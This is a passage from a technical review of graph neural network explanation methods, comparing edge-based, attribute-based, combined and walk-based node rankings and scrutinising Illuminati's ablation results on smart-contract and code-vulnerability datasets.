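Tests that keep parts of the graph make the opposite error. Neither the edge nor the attribute contributes anything without the other, so the two results add up to 0, although the edge and the attribute together contribute 6.

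No part of the 6 belongs to the edge alone, so any way of dividing it is a convention. Shapley values would give 3 to the edge and 3 to the attribute. GOAt, a method that Jesse He and colleagues discuss, writes the GNN's output as a sum of products and divides each product equally among its factors. Here the factors are the edge, the attribute and the GNN's learned weight, so each would get 2. Both conventions avoid the double counting.

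Multiplying the scores avoids it too. If an edge mask $m_e$ and an attribute mask $m_x$ scale the same message, the neighbour contributes $m_e m_x w_j x_j$, and the product of the masks is the share of the message that gets through. This is good support for the multiplication in Illuminati, at least for a single message. But the share doesn't measure how large the message is. Jesse He and colleagues prove that, with one linear layer, GNNExplainer's objective is highest when the explanation keeps every neighbour with a positive contribution and drops those with a negative one. Without the penalties, a neighbour that contributes 0.1 would therefore get the same full score as one that contributes 6.

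### Why the two masks have no unique values

The prediction depends on the two masks only through their product, so fitting the prediction cannot determine either one. In PyG's GNNExplainer, the attribute mask scales the input and the edge mask then scales the message. Suppose the best fit lets 36% of a message through. An edge score of 0.9 with an attribute score of 0.4 achieves this, but so do 0.6 with 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.9. The edge would rank differently in each case if edges were ranked by edge score alone, but the combined score is always 0.36. This is an argument for combining masks that were learned together.

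The ambiguity matters least for the most important messages. A message gets through in full only if the edge mask and the attribute mask are both 1. Either mask at 0 is enough to block it, and the other can then have any value. A useless neighbour could therefore get a high edge score because its attribute mask was already blocking the message.

The prediction does not determine the split, so it depends on the random starting values and the penalties. The size penalties in PyG are unequal and favour one kind of score over the other, regardless of what the GNN learned. In a graph of ten nodes with one attribute score each, lowering an attribute score reduces the penalty 20 times as much as lowering an edge score by the same amount, so the penalty favours high edge scores and low attribute scores. Because the attribute penalty is an average over nodes, this preference reverses once more than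 200 nodes influence the prediction.

The problem remains when a node sends several messages, even though they all share the same attribute mask. For a node with two outgoing edges, an attribute score of 0.5 with edge scores of 0.8 and 0.4 lets through exactly the same messages as an attribute score of 0.8 with edge scores of 0.5 and 0.25. The node's own edges keep their order, but their scores change relative to those of other nodes' edges. A GNN with more layers leaves less freedom in choosing the scores, because an edge also carries what its sender has received from other nodes, and changing the edge's score would change those messages as well.

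### The case for scoring only edges

A method that learns only an edge mask doesn't have this problem, and in the one-layer model it loses very little. The mask scales messages that contain the real attributes, so $z$ changes with the mask on neighbour $j$'s edge at a rate of $w_j x_j$, the neighbour's whole contribution. If the attribute is zero, the mask has no effect on the prediction and the size penalty pushes the mask down. The edge score already reflects the attribute, so multiplying it by an attribute score may count the attribute twice.

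Jesse He and colleagues showed this with a test that Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer designed in 2021. Each graph had 2,000 nodes, with 10 red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A one-layer GNN predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. The edges were all alike, so only the colour of the sender could make one more important than another. GNNExplainer, using an edge mask alone, kept the edges that supported the prediction and dropped the others. Its masks were almost identical to those from a much simpler rule, which scores an edge 1 if strengthening it would raise the predicted class's score and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, where 1 means that two masks are the same apart from their scale.

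The experiment also exposed a weakness in GNNExplainer. If the GNN predicts "more red", a blue neighbour is evidence against the prediction and a grey one is irrelevant, but both get a score of zero. Jesse He and colleagues recovered the opposing evidence by running GNNExplainer again with the other class as its target.

In the one-layer model, if a neighbour has only one edge, cutting that edge, setting the neighbour's attribute to zero and deleting the neighbour all lower $z$ by $w_j x_j$, so all three give the same ranking. Attribute scores also add little when the attributes carry no information, as in some synthetic graphs.

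This exact agreement fails in a GCN, because each message's weight depends on how many links its sender and receiver have. In the five-paper example from the first section, paper A's sum after one layer is 0.33 for "gene" and 0.74 for "neuron". Masking the edge from B to A or setting B's attributes to zero reduces "neuron" to 0.33, which ties it with "gene". Deleting the link leaves A with fewer links, which raises the weights on its remaining messages. The sum is then 0.50 for "gene" and 0.41 for "neuron".

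PyTorch Geometric, a common software library, has the same discrepancy. In its *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gcn_conv*, the layer computes these weights before it sends messages, and the edge mask then scales the messages. An explainer therefore learns its scores using the original link counts, but a test that deletes nodes from the graph changes those counts.

### A node's own attributes

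The one-layer model has so far left out the attributes of the node being classified. Suppose node T's own attribute contributes 5 to its score, and its two neighbours contribute 1 and $-2$. The total is 4, so the prediction is positive.

| Change | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Positive |
| Cut the edge that contributes 1 | 3 | Positive |
| Cut the edge that contributes −2 | 6 | Positive |
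| Cut both edges | 5 | Positive |
| Set T's own attribute to zero | −1 | Negative |

No combination of edge deletions makes the prediction negative, but removing T's own attribute does. An edge-only explanation would give its highest score to the neighbour that contributes 1, even though the prediction would not turn negative without it.

In *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) trained a GNN to simulate the spread of a disease. In the simulation, a sick person infects a contact unless the connection is only virtual or the contact is immune. For an immune person with several sick contacts, the correct prediction is "not infected" because of the person's own immunity, and cutting connections cannot change it.

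The test with coloured nodes could not reveal this problem. Jesse He and colleagues used a GraphSAGE network and switched off the separate weights that GraphSAGE normally applies to a node's own representation. This made the model match their theory, but it also stopped a node's own colour from affecting the prediction for that node.

If the self-loop counts as an edge, the objection is much weaker. Deleting T's self-loop lowers the score to $-1$, just as removing its attribute does, so an edge mask that includes self-loops could identify the right cause. Whether it includes them depends on the software:

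- PyG fixes the mask at 1 for self-loops that a GCN layer adds. The code in PyG detects them by comparing the number of messages with the number of mask entries. If some nodes already have self-loops in the input and others don't, the numbers differ, and the code replaces the existing self-loops' scores with 1 as well. If every node already has one, the numbers match and the code masks self-loops like any other edge.
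- DGL creates one mask entry for every edge stored in the graph, including self-loops. Its documentation has an example on molecules that loads the data with self-loops already in place, so each of them gets a score.

The same GCN could therefore yield an edge score for T's own attributes in DGL but not in PyG. When a self-loop does have a score, that score can reflect more than the node's own attributes, because in the second layer the self-loop carries T's representation after the first layer, which already includes information from its neighbours. GraphSAGE has no self-loop to score.

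### Paths that cancel and messages that pass through

T's own attribute mattered although no edge did, but an edge can also matter when a node's attributes do not. Suppose node S reaches T by two paths in a two-layer GNN. The path through P contributes 3, the path through Q contributes $-3$, and the GNN adds a constant of 1, so the score is 1 and the prediction is positive. Setting S's attributes to zero removes both contributions and leaves the score at 1. Cutting the path through P lowers the score to $-2$ and flips the prediction.

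A linear GNN that treats all edges alike could not produce this example, because two paths of the same length would contribute the same amount. To produce it, a GNN would need different weights for different edge types, or a nonlinear function that responds differently at P and Q. Many GNNs have one or the other.

An attribute mask learned on its own would give S a low importance score, because S's attributes have no net effect and the size penalty pushes the score down. An edge mask would tend to keep the path through P and close the one through Q, which raises the GNN's output score to 4. S's attributes then affect the output, so an attribute mask learned alongside the edge mask could give S a high importance score. Whether S is important depends on the question, because deleting S would leave the prediction unchanged, but the GNN still uses S's attributes in two opposing ways.

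A second difficulty with several layers is that nodes pass on what they receive. In the five-paper example, D's words reach A through C. Suppose D's words contribute 6 to the prediction for A and C's own words contribute nothing. That contribution depends on both edges, so a rule that credits each edge to its sender ranks C as high as D, even though C only passed on D's words.

Illuminati has the opposite problem because it multiplies the score of the edge from C to A by the score of C's own attributes, which should be close to zero. The message that carries the whole contribution to A therefore gets almost no score, although C still gets credit for receiving D's message. The product argument is exact only in the first layer, where a message contains the sender's original attributes. In later layers, a message contains the sender's current representation instead, which Illuminati does not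 score.

### Pooling

In graph classification, a node's attributes can also affect the prediction through the node's own representation, without passing along an edge. Suppose a one-layer GNN scores a molecule by adding up its final node representations. One atom contributes 4 through its own representation and 1 through the message it sends to a neighbour. Cutting its only edge lowers the total by 1, and removing its attributes lowers it by 5. The edge score would understate the atom's importance even though the atom has only one edge.

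The problem is clearest for an atom with no edges, such as the sodium in a salt, which a chemical dataset might record without bonds. This atom could decide the prediction, but an edge mask has no entry for it. Illuminati's node score has no value for it either, because that score uses attributes only through messages. The combination of edge and attribute scores would need an extra term for each node's direct contribution to the pooled result.

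Explanations also depend on the type of pooling. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that sums and means pass credit back to all their inputs, while a maximum passes it back to only one. If two contacts are equally sick and the GNN takes the maximum, an explanation may include only one of them. Removing the edge or the attributes of just one contact doesn't change the maximum, because the two contacts are redundant. Multiplying the edge and attribute scores does not solve this problem.

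### Edge gradients and edge removal

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when an input changes slightly. Baldassarre and Azizpour noted that standard gradient methods assign no importance to edges that have no data of their own, even though the presence of an edge is itself information. One solution is to treat each edge as an input with a value of 1 and take the gradient with respect to that value, which gives an edge gradient. Another, called occlusion, is to delete the edge and record the change in output.

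In the one-layer model, the gradient with respect to an edge's value equals the drop in score when the edge is deleted. With more layers the two can differ, even if the network is linear, because the same edge can be used in more than one layer. Suppose that T's self-loop has the value $\omega$ and carries T's attribute, worth 4, through both layers of a two-layer network. The attribute then contributes $4\omega^2$ to the score. The gradient of this contribution at $\omega = 1$ is 8, but deleting the self-loop lowers the score by only 4.

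Jesse He and colleagues show that the difference disappears in linear GNNs if each layer has its own copy of every edge. The contribution in the example becomes $4\omega_1\omega_2$, where $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the values of the edge's two copies. The gradient for each copy is 4, and so is the effect of deleting it. Within one layer, the edge contributions also add up to the output, so deleting any group of edges from that layer changes the output by the sum of their scores. Adding scores across layers counts each contribution once per layer, which is why the gradient in the example was 8.

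The formula for one of these contributions has three factors: the effect of the receiving node on the final output, the effect of the sender on the receiver, and the sender's current representation. This further supports edge-only explanation, since an edge gradient includes the sender's representation. But the gradient doesn't show whether the information in that representation came from the sender's own attributes or from another node.

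Nonlinear functions break the equality. Suppose a hidden value is the sum of 2 and $-5$ from two neighbours, and the GNN sets negative values to zero. A slight change to the second edge has no effect, so its gradient is zero, but deleting that edge raises the hidden value from 0 to 2. Jesse He and colleagues extend their result to such networks on average, but only by assuming that every hidden unit is active independently and with the same probability. Trained GNNs are unlikely to satisfy that assumption, because neighbouring nodes often receive much of the same information.

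The equations also explain why GNNExplainer's masks so often resemble the signs of the edge gradients. If an edge's gradient is positive at every mask value between 0 and 1, raising the mask value helps the prediction, so the best value is 1. If the gradient is negative throughout, the best value is 0. This reasoning covers one edge at a time, whereas GNNExplainer adjusts all the mask values together.

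To see how often the condition holds, Jesse He and colleagues trained three types of GNN, with one to five layers, on five node-classification and three graph-classification datasets. They lowered the mask values from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether each gradient changed sign. Only a small percentage did in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification, so the theory has much better support for node classification. On a synthetic task in which a four-layer GNN had to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node, the average similarity between GNNExplainer and the sign rule was 0.85, clearly lower than in the one-layer test.

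High similarity means only that two methods agree, not that either one ranks nodes correctly. A rule that gives every helpful edge the same score cannot rank those edges.

### Scoring walks and groups of edges

The edges from D to C and from C to A pose the same problem as an edge and an attribute do. Deleting either edge removes the whole contribution of 6, so adding the two effects gives 12. Splitting the 6 between the edges would again be a convention. Walk-based methods avoid having to split it by giving one score to the whole route.

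A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for each stage of the network from the input to the last layer. It can stay at a node by using a self-loop. Schnake and colleagues introduced GNN-LRP, which works backwards from the output and divides the credit at each node among the nodes that sent it messages, according to how much each contributed. It scores a walk by multiplying these shares along it. Each share depends on the edge, the sender's representation and the GNN's weights, so the score depends jointly on attributes and connections.

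Scoring walks handles the earlier examples well. In the linear case, the walk that stays at T gets 5 for T's own attribute. Where the two paths cancel, the walk through P gets 3 and the walk through Q gets $-3$, while a single score for S would be 0. The walk from D through C to A is counted once, with a score of 6.

The drawback is that the number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. If every node can receive from four nodes, including itself, a five-layer GNN has 1,024 walks that end at any one node. Users often want a score for a group of nodes instead, which GNN-LRP defines as the total for all walks that never leave the group. In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed how to compute this total in a single backward pass, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers. They also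 developed a version that includes walks outside the group with less weight, and report that it ranked nodes better.

One example is a molecule that causes mutations. The main evidence that it does so is a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) next to a ring of carbon atoms. A method that scored atoms separately divided the credit among them, while the walk-based scores showed large joint contributions from carbon with nitrogen and from nitrogen with oxygen. The walk-based scores fit the chemistry better, since a lone oxygen or nitrogen atom doesn't make a molecule mutagenic.

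In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, the same group (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) searched for the most important individual walks. A node's representation contains many numbers, so a walk between nodes is a sum of many finer walks between individual numbers. They can find the best of these finer walks exactly, but can only approximate the best walk between nodes. Jesse He and colleagues describe their own search for the best walk between nodes as exact. This is doubtful in general, because the search keeps only one partial walk for each node at each layer, and the best partial walk may not lead to the best complete one. In the infection task, however, it recovered 99.07% of the correct paths, compared with 91.12% for the earlier approximation.

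Other methods score groups of edges without following walks. In *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) add edges to an explanation one at a time and score each by how much it improves on the edges already chosen. In one molecule, a nitrogen–oxygen bond alone gave a 0.72 probability of the predicted class, "mutagenic", and both such bonds in the nitro group gave 0.95. A nitrogen–carbon bond alone gave 0.31, and adding a carbon–carbon bond raised this to only 0.35. The second nitrogen–oxygen bond clearly helped, but these figures alone do not prove that the two bonds contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions. That would require comparing each bond with the prediction when neither is present. Wang and colleagues score only edges and leave node attributes for future work.

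Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, divide the graph into clusters and then measure the effect of deleting each one. They argue against methods that focus on nodes, since selecting an edge also selects the nodes at its ends. Selecting edges does determine which nodes appear in the explanation, but it doesn't show whether a node is there for its attributes or its position, and it leaves out nodes without edges. Their clusters also depend only on the graph's edges. The procedure starts from the nodes with the most edges and splits a cluster according to its ratio of edges to nodes, so it would divide two molecules with the same shape identically even if their atoms were different.

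The finer walks that Xiong and colleagues search for come closest to scoring edges and attributes together. Each walk starts at one attribute of one node, such as the word "neuron" in paper D, and follows specific edges to the prediction. However, even the strongest walk can be a misleading summary, because many weak walks along another route may add up to more, making that route more important overall.

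## Ablations that rank nodes by edges, by attributes or by both

An edge score can already reflect the attributes that a message carries, but in graph classification attributes can also reach the prediction without passing along any edge. Which effect matters more depends on the GNN and the data, so whether a node ranking needs both edge and attribute scores can't be determined from the equations alone. The most direct test is an ablation, which switches off one score in a method that uses both and measures how much worse the ranking becomes. He et al. did this with Illuminati on five datasets.

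### The five datasets and the results

All five tasks are graph classification. Two use smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. A contract has a reentrancy flaw if another program can call back into it before the first call finishes, for example to withdraw the same money twice. A contract with an infinite loop never stops running. The other three use ordinary programs with flaws from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. In CWE-415 a program frees the same memory twice, in CWE-416 it uses memory after freeing it, and in CWE-476 it follows a null pointer, which points to nothing.

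For each dataset, a GNN labels whole contracts or programs as vulnerable or safe. He et al. ranked the nodes of each graph, kept either half of them or six, and ran the GNN again on those. The Essentialness Percentage (EP) is the share of predictions that stayed the same. The numbers of test graphs in the table below are inferred from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Test graphs | Combined | Edge-only | Attribute-only | Gain over the better single score |
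|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 331 | 93.4 | 83.4 | 67.4 | +10.0 |
| Infinite loop | 261 | 78.2 | 72.8 | 72.0 | +5.4 |
| CWE-415 | 334 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 83.5 | +4.5 |
| CWE-416 | 334 | 80.8 | 74.9 | 81.4 | −0.6 |
| CWE-476 | 334 | 97.3 | 80.2 | 95.5 | +1.8 |

(Anyone checking these numbers should know that the text of the ablation points to the wrong table for the combined scores. The matching figures are in the table before it.)

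The combined ranking comes first on four of the five datasets. It scores 87.5 on average, compared with 80.0 for the attribute-only ranking and 78.8 for the edge-only ranking. Neither of the single-score rankings is clearly better, because each does badly on a dataset where the other does well.

Using the better single score on each dataset would give an average of 83.3, but this requires knowing in advance which score is better. So a little under half of the combined ranking's advantage comes from not having to make that choice, and the rest comes from the combination doing better than either score alone. The first benefit may be more valuable to a user with a new dataset.

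### How much of the gain could be chance

With about 330 test graphs, these percentages are approximate. For an EP of 81% on 334 graphs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{334}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points, so another sample of similar programs could easily give a figure 4 points higher or lower. The attribute-only ranking's lead on CWE-416 amounts to two programs, 272 against 270. That is a tie, although a tie is still awkward for the claim that ranking nodes well requires both scores.

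The other gains need a slightly different calculation because all three rankings were tested on the same graphs. The calculation depends on how many graphs kept their label under one ranking but not the other. On Reentrancy, the combined ranking failed on 22 contracts and the edge-only ranking on 55, so their outcomes differed on at most 77 contracts. A net gain of 33 out of 77 is far more than chance would normally produce.

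The gains on the next three datasets are less certain. On Infinite loop, the combined ranking preserved 14 more predictions than the edge-only ranking. This gain would be significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings gave different outcomes on about 50 contracts or fewer, and they could have differed on as many as 128. On CWE-415, the gain of 15 programs would be significant if the rankings differed on fewer than about 60 programs. On CWE-476, the gain of six programs would be significant if they differed on at most nine. We can't tell from the percentages how often the rankings differed, so any of these three gains could be due to chance.

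This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of test graphs. Retraining the GNN or initializing the masks with different random numbers would add more.

### Structure-driven and attribute-driven datasets

On Reentrancy, ranking by attributes alone is 26 points worse than the combined ranking, while ranking by edges alone is 10 points worse. He and colleagues conclude that the GNN's predictions there depend mostly on structure. They draw the opposite conclusion for CWE-416 and CWE-476, because ranking by edges alone is 5.9 points worse on the first and 17.1 points worse on the second, while ranking by attributes alone is almost as good as the combined ranking on both.

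The evidence is strong for Reentrancy and CWE-476, where the two single-score rankings differ by more than 50 graphs. It is weaker for CWE-416, where they differ by 22. For Infinite loop and CWE-415, they differ by two graphs each, so neither description fits.

For Reentrancy, the conclusion makes sense, since the flaw depends on the order in which functions call one another. For CWE-476, it fits the case study described earlier, in which a GNN labelled a program as vulnerable because of an attribute, a symbol in a condition, rather than the faulty pointer. But if the safe and vulnerable programs in the training data differ mainly in such symbols, attributes drive the predictions because of the choice of training examples. A GNN trained on other examples of the same flaw might depend on structure instead.

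A high EP for the attribute-only ranking doesn't mean that the GNN could work without edges. The ablation compares ways of choosing nodes, and the GNN then receives both the attributes of the chosen nodes and the edges between them, even when the ranking used only one kind of score.

Pooling could also explain the results on CWE-476. The attribute-only ranking might do well mainly because it captures each node's direct contribution to the pooled vector, which an edge mask misses, even if the messages between nodes also matter a great deal.

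All five datasets are for graph classification, so the ablation can't show whether adding attribute scores helps as much in node classification. It might help less there, since everything a neighbour contributes arrives along edges and an edge mask would miss much less. The classified node's own attributes don't arrive along edges, but a node-classification test has to keep that node whatever its score.

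### Shared and node-specific attribute masks

He and colleagues also tested whether each node needs its own attribute mask or whether all nodes can share one, as in GNNExplainer. On Reentrancy, node-specific masks gave an EP of 92.7, compared with 74.3 for a shared mask. On CWE-416, the shared mask gave the higher EP, 87.4 compared with 85.3.

The Reentrancy result strongly supports node-specific masks. The shared mask did worse than the 83.4 that the main ablation reports for edges alone, so if the two experiments are comparable, multiplying by a poor attribute score was worse than ignoring attributes. One reason could be that a shared mask gives the same attribute score to any two nodes with the same attributes, which would be a problem if many functions in a contract differ only in what they call.

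On CWE-416, the shared mask leads by only seven programs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that node-specific masks don't always justify their many extra parameters.

The figures for node-specific masks don't match those in the main ablation. The figure for Reentrancy is 92.7 instead of 93.4, a difference of two contracts, but the figure for CWE-416 is 85.3 instead of 80.8, a difference of 15 programs. The settings may have differed, since comparing the two kinds of mask requires a score for every attribute, while the main ablation may have used Illuminati's option to rank nodes with a single attribute score per node. The 4.5-point difference between the two CWE-416 figures for the same method is much larger than the 0.6 points that separate the combined and attribute-only rankings on that dataset.

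### Keeping nodes and removing them

He and colleagues also ran the opposite test, deleting the top-ranked nodes instead of keeping them. In this test, a lower EP on the remaining graph is better.

*Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) still uses this pair of tests, under the names Fidelity− and Fidelity+. Fidelity− is the share of predictions that change when only the important part is kept (1 minus EP), so lower is better. Fidelity+ is the share that change when the important part is removed, so higher is better. The same ranking can score well on one and badly on the other when important nodes duplicate each other, as papers B and C did in the earlier example.

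### Default labels

In these experiments, the smart-contract models default to "vulnerable" and the models for other programs default to "benign", so a graph that has the default label may keep it no matter which nodes remain.

This raises every EP figure and makes the rankings look more alike than they are. Suppose 60% of the Reentrancy contracts kept their label regardless of the ranking. All of the 10-point gain would then come from the other 40%, where it would be 25 points. A random ranking would score at least 60, so the attribute-only ranking, at 67.4, would beat it by at most 7.4 points. Reporting EP separately for graphs with and without the default label would show how much each ranking contributes.

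The default label also limits the removal test. Deleting nodes from a program that the GNN classifies as benign will rarely change the prediction to vulnerable, so the prediction can stay the same whether the ranking is good or bad. The test is therefore informative mainly for programs that the GNN classifies as vulnerable.

BA-2motifs, a synthetic dataset of random graphs, is an extreme example. Half of its graphs contain a house-shaped pattern and half contain a ring of five nodes. He and colleagues report an EP of 41.0 for every method they tested on it. The methods choose nodes in very different ways, so they would be unlikely to preserve exactly the same number of predictions if the choice had any effect. The GNN probably gave every reduced graph the same label, and 41% of the full graphs already had that label. If so, the test measured the mix of labels rather than the quality of the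 explanations.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The GNN was trained on whole contracts and whole programs, so a six-node explanation may be unlike anything in its training data. If the prediction changes, the ranking might have missed something important, or the GNN might be unreliable on such an unusual input. For example, a GNN that sums its node representations gets a much smaller total from six nodes than from 60, even if the six are well chosen.

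*GInX-Eval* (2023) demonstrates the problem by comparing a GNN's internal representations of explanations with those of whole molecules. The explanations for a toxic molecule were closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones. A correct explanation could therefore fail the test, because the GNN would misclassify the toxic part once it was separated from the rest of the molecule. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) similarly notes that in many applications the explanation would rarely or never occur as a graph by itself.

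This problem may affect some rankings more than others, which would make the comparison between them unfair. *GInX-Eval* notes that tests of this kind penalize methods whose explanations fall into disconnected pieces, because messages can't pass between the pieces. In Illuminati's ablation, the nodes at both ends of a high-scoring edge tend to rank highly too, so edge-only and combined rankings will often select connected pairs. An attribute-only ranking has no such tendency, so its top six nodes could be scattered across the program with no edges between them.

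This bias could partly explain the attribute-only ranking's poor result on Reentrancy. If the kept functions were not neighbours, a GNN that relies on calls between functions would lose all of those calls, even if each function was important in the full contract. The bias works against the attribute-only ranking, so it can't explain why that ranking does so well on CWE-476. In this respect, the CWE-476 result looks more trustworthy than the Reentrancy result.

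### Related tests by other groups

No other group appears to have repeated Illuminati's ablation. Much of the later work in computer security compares explainers that produce the same kind of score. For instance, the methods in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) all assign weights to edges. However, several studies of vulnerability detection include methods that produce different kinds of scores, and these offer indirect evidence.

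The closest test to an ablation that ranks nodes by edges, by attributes or by both is in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (2021), by Ganz, Härterich and colleagues. They trained GNNs on three collections of real code: Devign (from the FFmpeg and QEMU projects), ReVeal (from Chromium and Debian) and Vulas (from open-source Java projects). They then ranked the nodes with 12 explanation methods, passing edge scores on to the adjacent nodes where necessary. For each method, they removed between 1% and 75% of the nodes, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how far the model's performance fell. The table gives the area under the curve of this fall for some of the methods, so higher is better.

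| Method | What it scores | Devign | ReVeal | Vulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Attributes | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | Attributes | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| CAM | Final node representations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| GNNExplainer | Edges | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| PGExplainer | Edges | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GNN-LRP | Walks | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Random ranking | Nothing | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

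The best method on each dataset doesn't score edges, and GNNExplainer beat the random ranking only on Vulas. These results don't clearly support using attribute scores, either alone or with edge scores, because the two attribute-based methods differ more from each other than from the edge-based ones. SmoothGrad was the best method on Vulas but no better than random on Devign, while Integrated Gradients was the best on Devign but about as good as random on Vulas. On ReVeal, only CAM did better than random. CAM scores the representations in the last layer, which already mix a node's attributes with information from its neighbours, so its success doesn't favour either kind of score.

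The Devign results are especially hard to interpret because that model was only 56% accurate on a dataset with equal numbers of safe and vulnerable functions. An explanation can describe a poor model faithfully, but ablating nodes can lower this model's accuracy by only about six percentage points before it reaches chance.

Ganz and colleagues also removed random edges and measured how much each method's top nodes changed. The top nodes changed faster on Devign and Vulas than on ReVeal, which they suggest could mean that the Devign and Vulas models focus on edges. Yet attribute-based methods ranked the nodes best on those two datasets. If the suggestion is right, an attribute-based ranking can perform best even when the model depends heavily on structure. This is a reason for caution about the labels "structure-driven" and "attribute-driven" in the Illuminati results, because those labels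 are based on which ranking performed best.

Methods that scored well in the removal test did not necessarily give meaningful explanations. On Vulas, SmoothGrad gave high scores only to syntax-tree edges, which describe how a line of code is written, and ignored edges that describe how data moves through the program. PGExplainer scored lower in the test but gave more weight to data flow, which a security expert would normally examine. Ganz and colleagues see this as a sign that the GNNs learned accidental patterns in the datasets. They still recommend GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating flaws. In *Coca*, Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024) share the concern about accidental patterns and propose making the detector more robust before explaining it.

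### Comparisons with patched code

Other studies compare explanations with the lines that programmers changed to fix a flaw. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*, applied six explainers to four detectors on Big-Vul, a dataset of flaws from 348 open-source projects. GradCAM and DeepLIFT, which work backwards through the GNN from its output, were the most effective. PGExplainer and SubgraphX were the least effective, behind GNNExplainer. For every detector, each explainer's top nodes overlapped with those of the others by less than 35% on average.

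Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the detectors, whose precision was below 55%. Methods such as GNNExplainer alter a program and observe the new prediction, and an unreliable detector may misclassify the altered program. The problem of unfamiliar inputs, which affects the evaluation of explanations, also arises here during the search for one.

GNNExplainer did better than the alternatives in two other comparisons. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) also uses Big-Vul and keeps the top eight edges. GNNExplainer's explanations included a changed line in 53% to 61% of cases, depending on the type of GNN, compared with 42% to 56% for GradCAM and 47% to 55% for DeepLIFT. In *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations* (2021), GNNExplainer had an accuracy of 0.67 with five statements in the explanation, compared with 0.59 for both a gradient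 method and attention weights.

These studies used different detectors and explanation sizes. Hu and colleagues selected a percentage of nodes, while the 2024 comparison selected a fixed number of edges. Because such changes can reverse the order of the methods, a result from a single setup, including Illuminati's, is weak evidence about which kind of score is better in general. These studies also measure agreement with the patch, whereas EP measures agreement with the model.

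An experiment by Hu and colleagues bears more directly on how edges and attributes interact. They renamed every variable in a program, which should change the node attributes but not the edges. If edge scores depended only on structure, the explanation should hardly have changed. But GNNExplainer's top nodes before and after the renaming overlapped by less than 25%, while PGExplainer's overlapped by more than 60%. These changes would be expected if edge scores also depend on attributes, as the equations suggest. The low overlap could also be noise, since GNNExplainer starts from random values and can give different answers for the same program. Running it twice on the unchanged program would show how much of the change is noise.

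*Measuring What Matters* (2026) grades each method's attribute scores and edge scores separately. On node classification, GNNExplainer's attribute scores get 0.90 for pertinence, but its edge scores get only 0.54. Integrated Gradients gets 0.94 and 0.87. An explainer can therefore be good at one kind of score and poor at the other, in which case multiplying the two might rank nodes worse than using the better one alone. Separate grades can't show whether it does, because that requires ranking the same nodes by edges, by attributes and by both.

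## Benchmarks on node classification

He and colleagues tested Illuminati on node classification only once, using two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer. Citeseer has 3,327 papers, 4,732 links, six classes and 3,703 attributes per paper. For each dataset they trained a two-layer GCN, which classified 80.7% of test papers correctly on Cora and 71.1% on Citeseer. They then ranked the nodes in each test paper's computation graph with Illuminati and, separately, with GNNExplainer, kept the top five or ten, and ran the GCN again. Illuminati's EP was 7.1 percentage points higher on average, and its lead was clearest when few nodes remained. This makes sense because a paper averages about four links in Cora and three in Citeseer, so ten nodes are often enough to include the paper and all its direct neighbours, and the ranking matters less.

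The lead is probably not due to chance. The standard split of each dataset has 1,000 test papers, so a lead of 7.1 points is 71 papers. Even if the two methods had given different outcomes on every paper, a lead that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40.

He and colleagues write that the result proves the need to consider edges and attributes jointly, but the two methods differ in more than their use of attributes. Illuminati also learns with near-binary masks, scores the two directions of a link separately, and has its own rule for turning message scores into node scores. He and colleagues ran no edge-only or attribute-only version of Illuminati on Cora or Citeseer, so their experiments don't show how much of the 7.1 points came from the attribute scores.

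Across the five security datasets in Illuminati's graph-classification ablation, the edge-only version had an average EP of 78.8, and GNNExplainer had 79.0. The other differences between the methods therefore roughly cancelled out on average. If they also did so on Cora, attributes would explain most of the gain there. But on individual datasets, the edge-only version ranged from 2.1 points above GNNExplainer to 4.8 points below it. Cora also involves a different GNN and a different task, so the other differences could have helped or hurt Illuminati there.

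### Ranking a paper's neighbours

Llorente and colleagues studied how much a node's classification depends on each of the other nodes in its computation graph. They call all of these nodes neighbours, including those two steps away. They trained two-layer GCNs and graph attention networks (GATs), with and without self-loops, on each of the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed.

Four of their six methods start from the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each attribute. To get one number per neighbour, they averaged the absolute values of the gradients over the attributes. Their version of GNNExplainer learned one mask value per node, and for PGExplainer they gave each edge's score to its sender. The study therefore compares five attribute-only rankings with one edge-only ranking and includes no ranking that combines the two.

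To grade a ranking, they deleted neighbours in steps of 10%, starting from the top, and recorded the share of predictions that stayed the same. This share, which they call loyalty, has the same formula as EP. A good ranking should have a low area under the loyalty curve, because deleting important neighbours first should change many predictions early. For inverse loyalty, they started from the bottom of the ranking, and the area should be high. If a ranking contains no information, both orders change about as many predictions, so the two areas are about the same.

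The table gives loyalty and then inverse loyalty for GCNs with self-loops. SmoothGrad stands for the gradient methods, whose results were almost identical.

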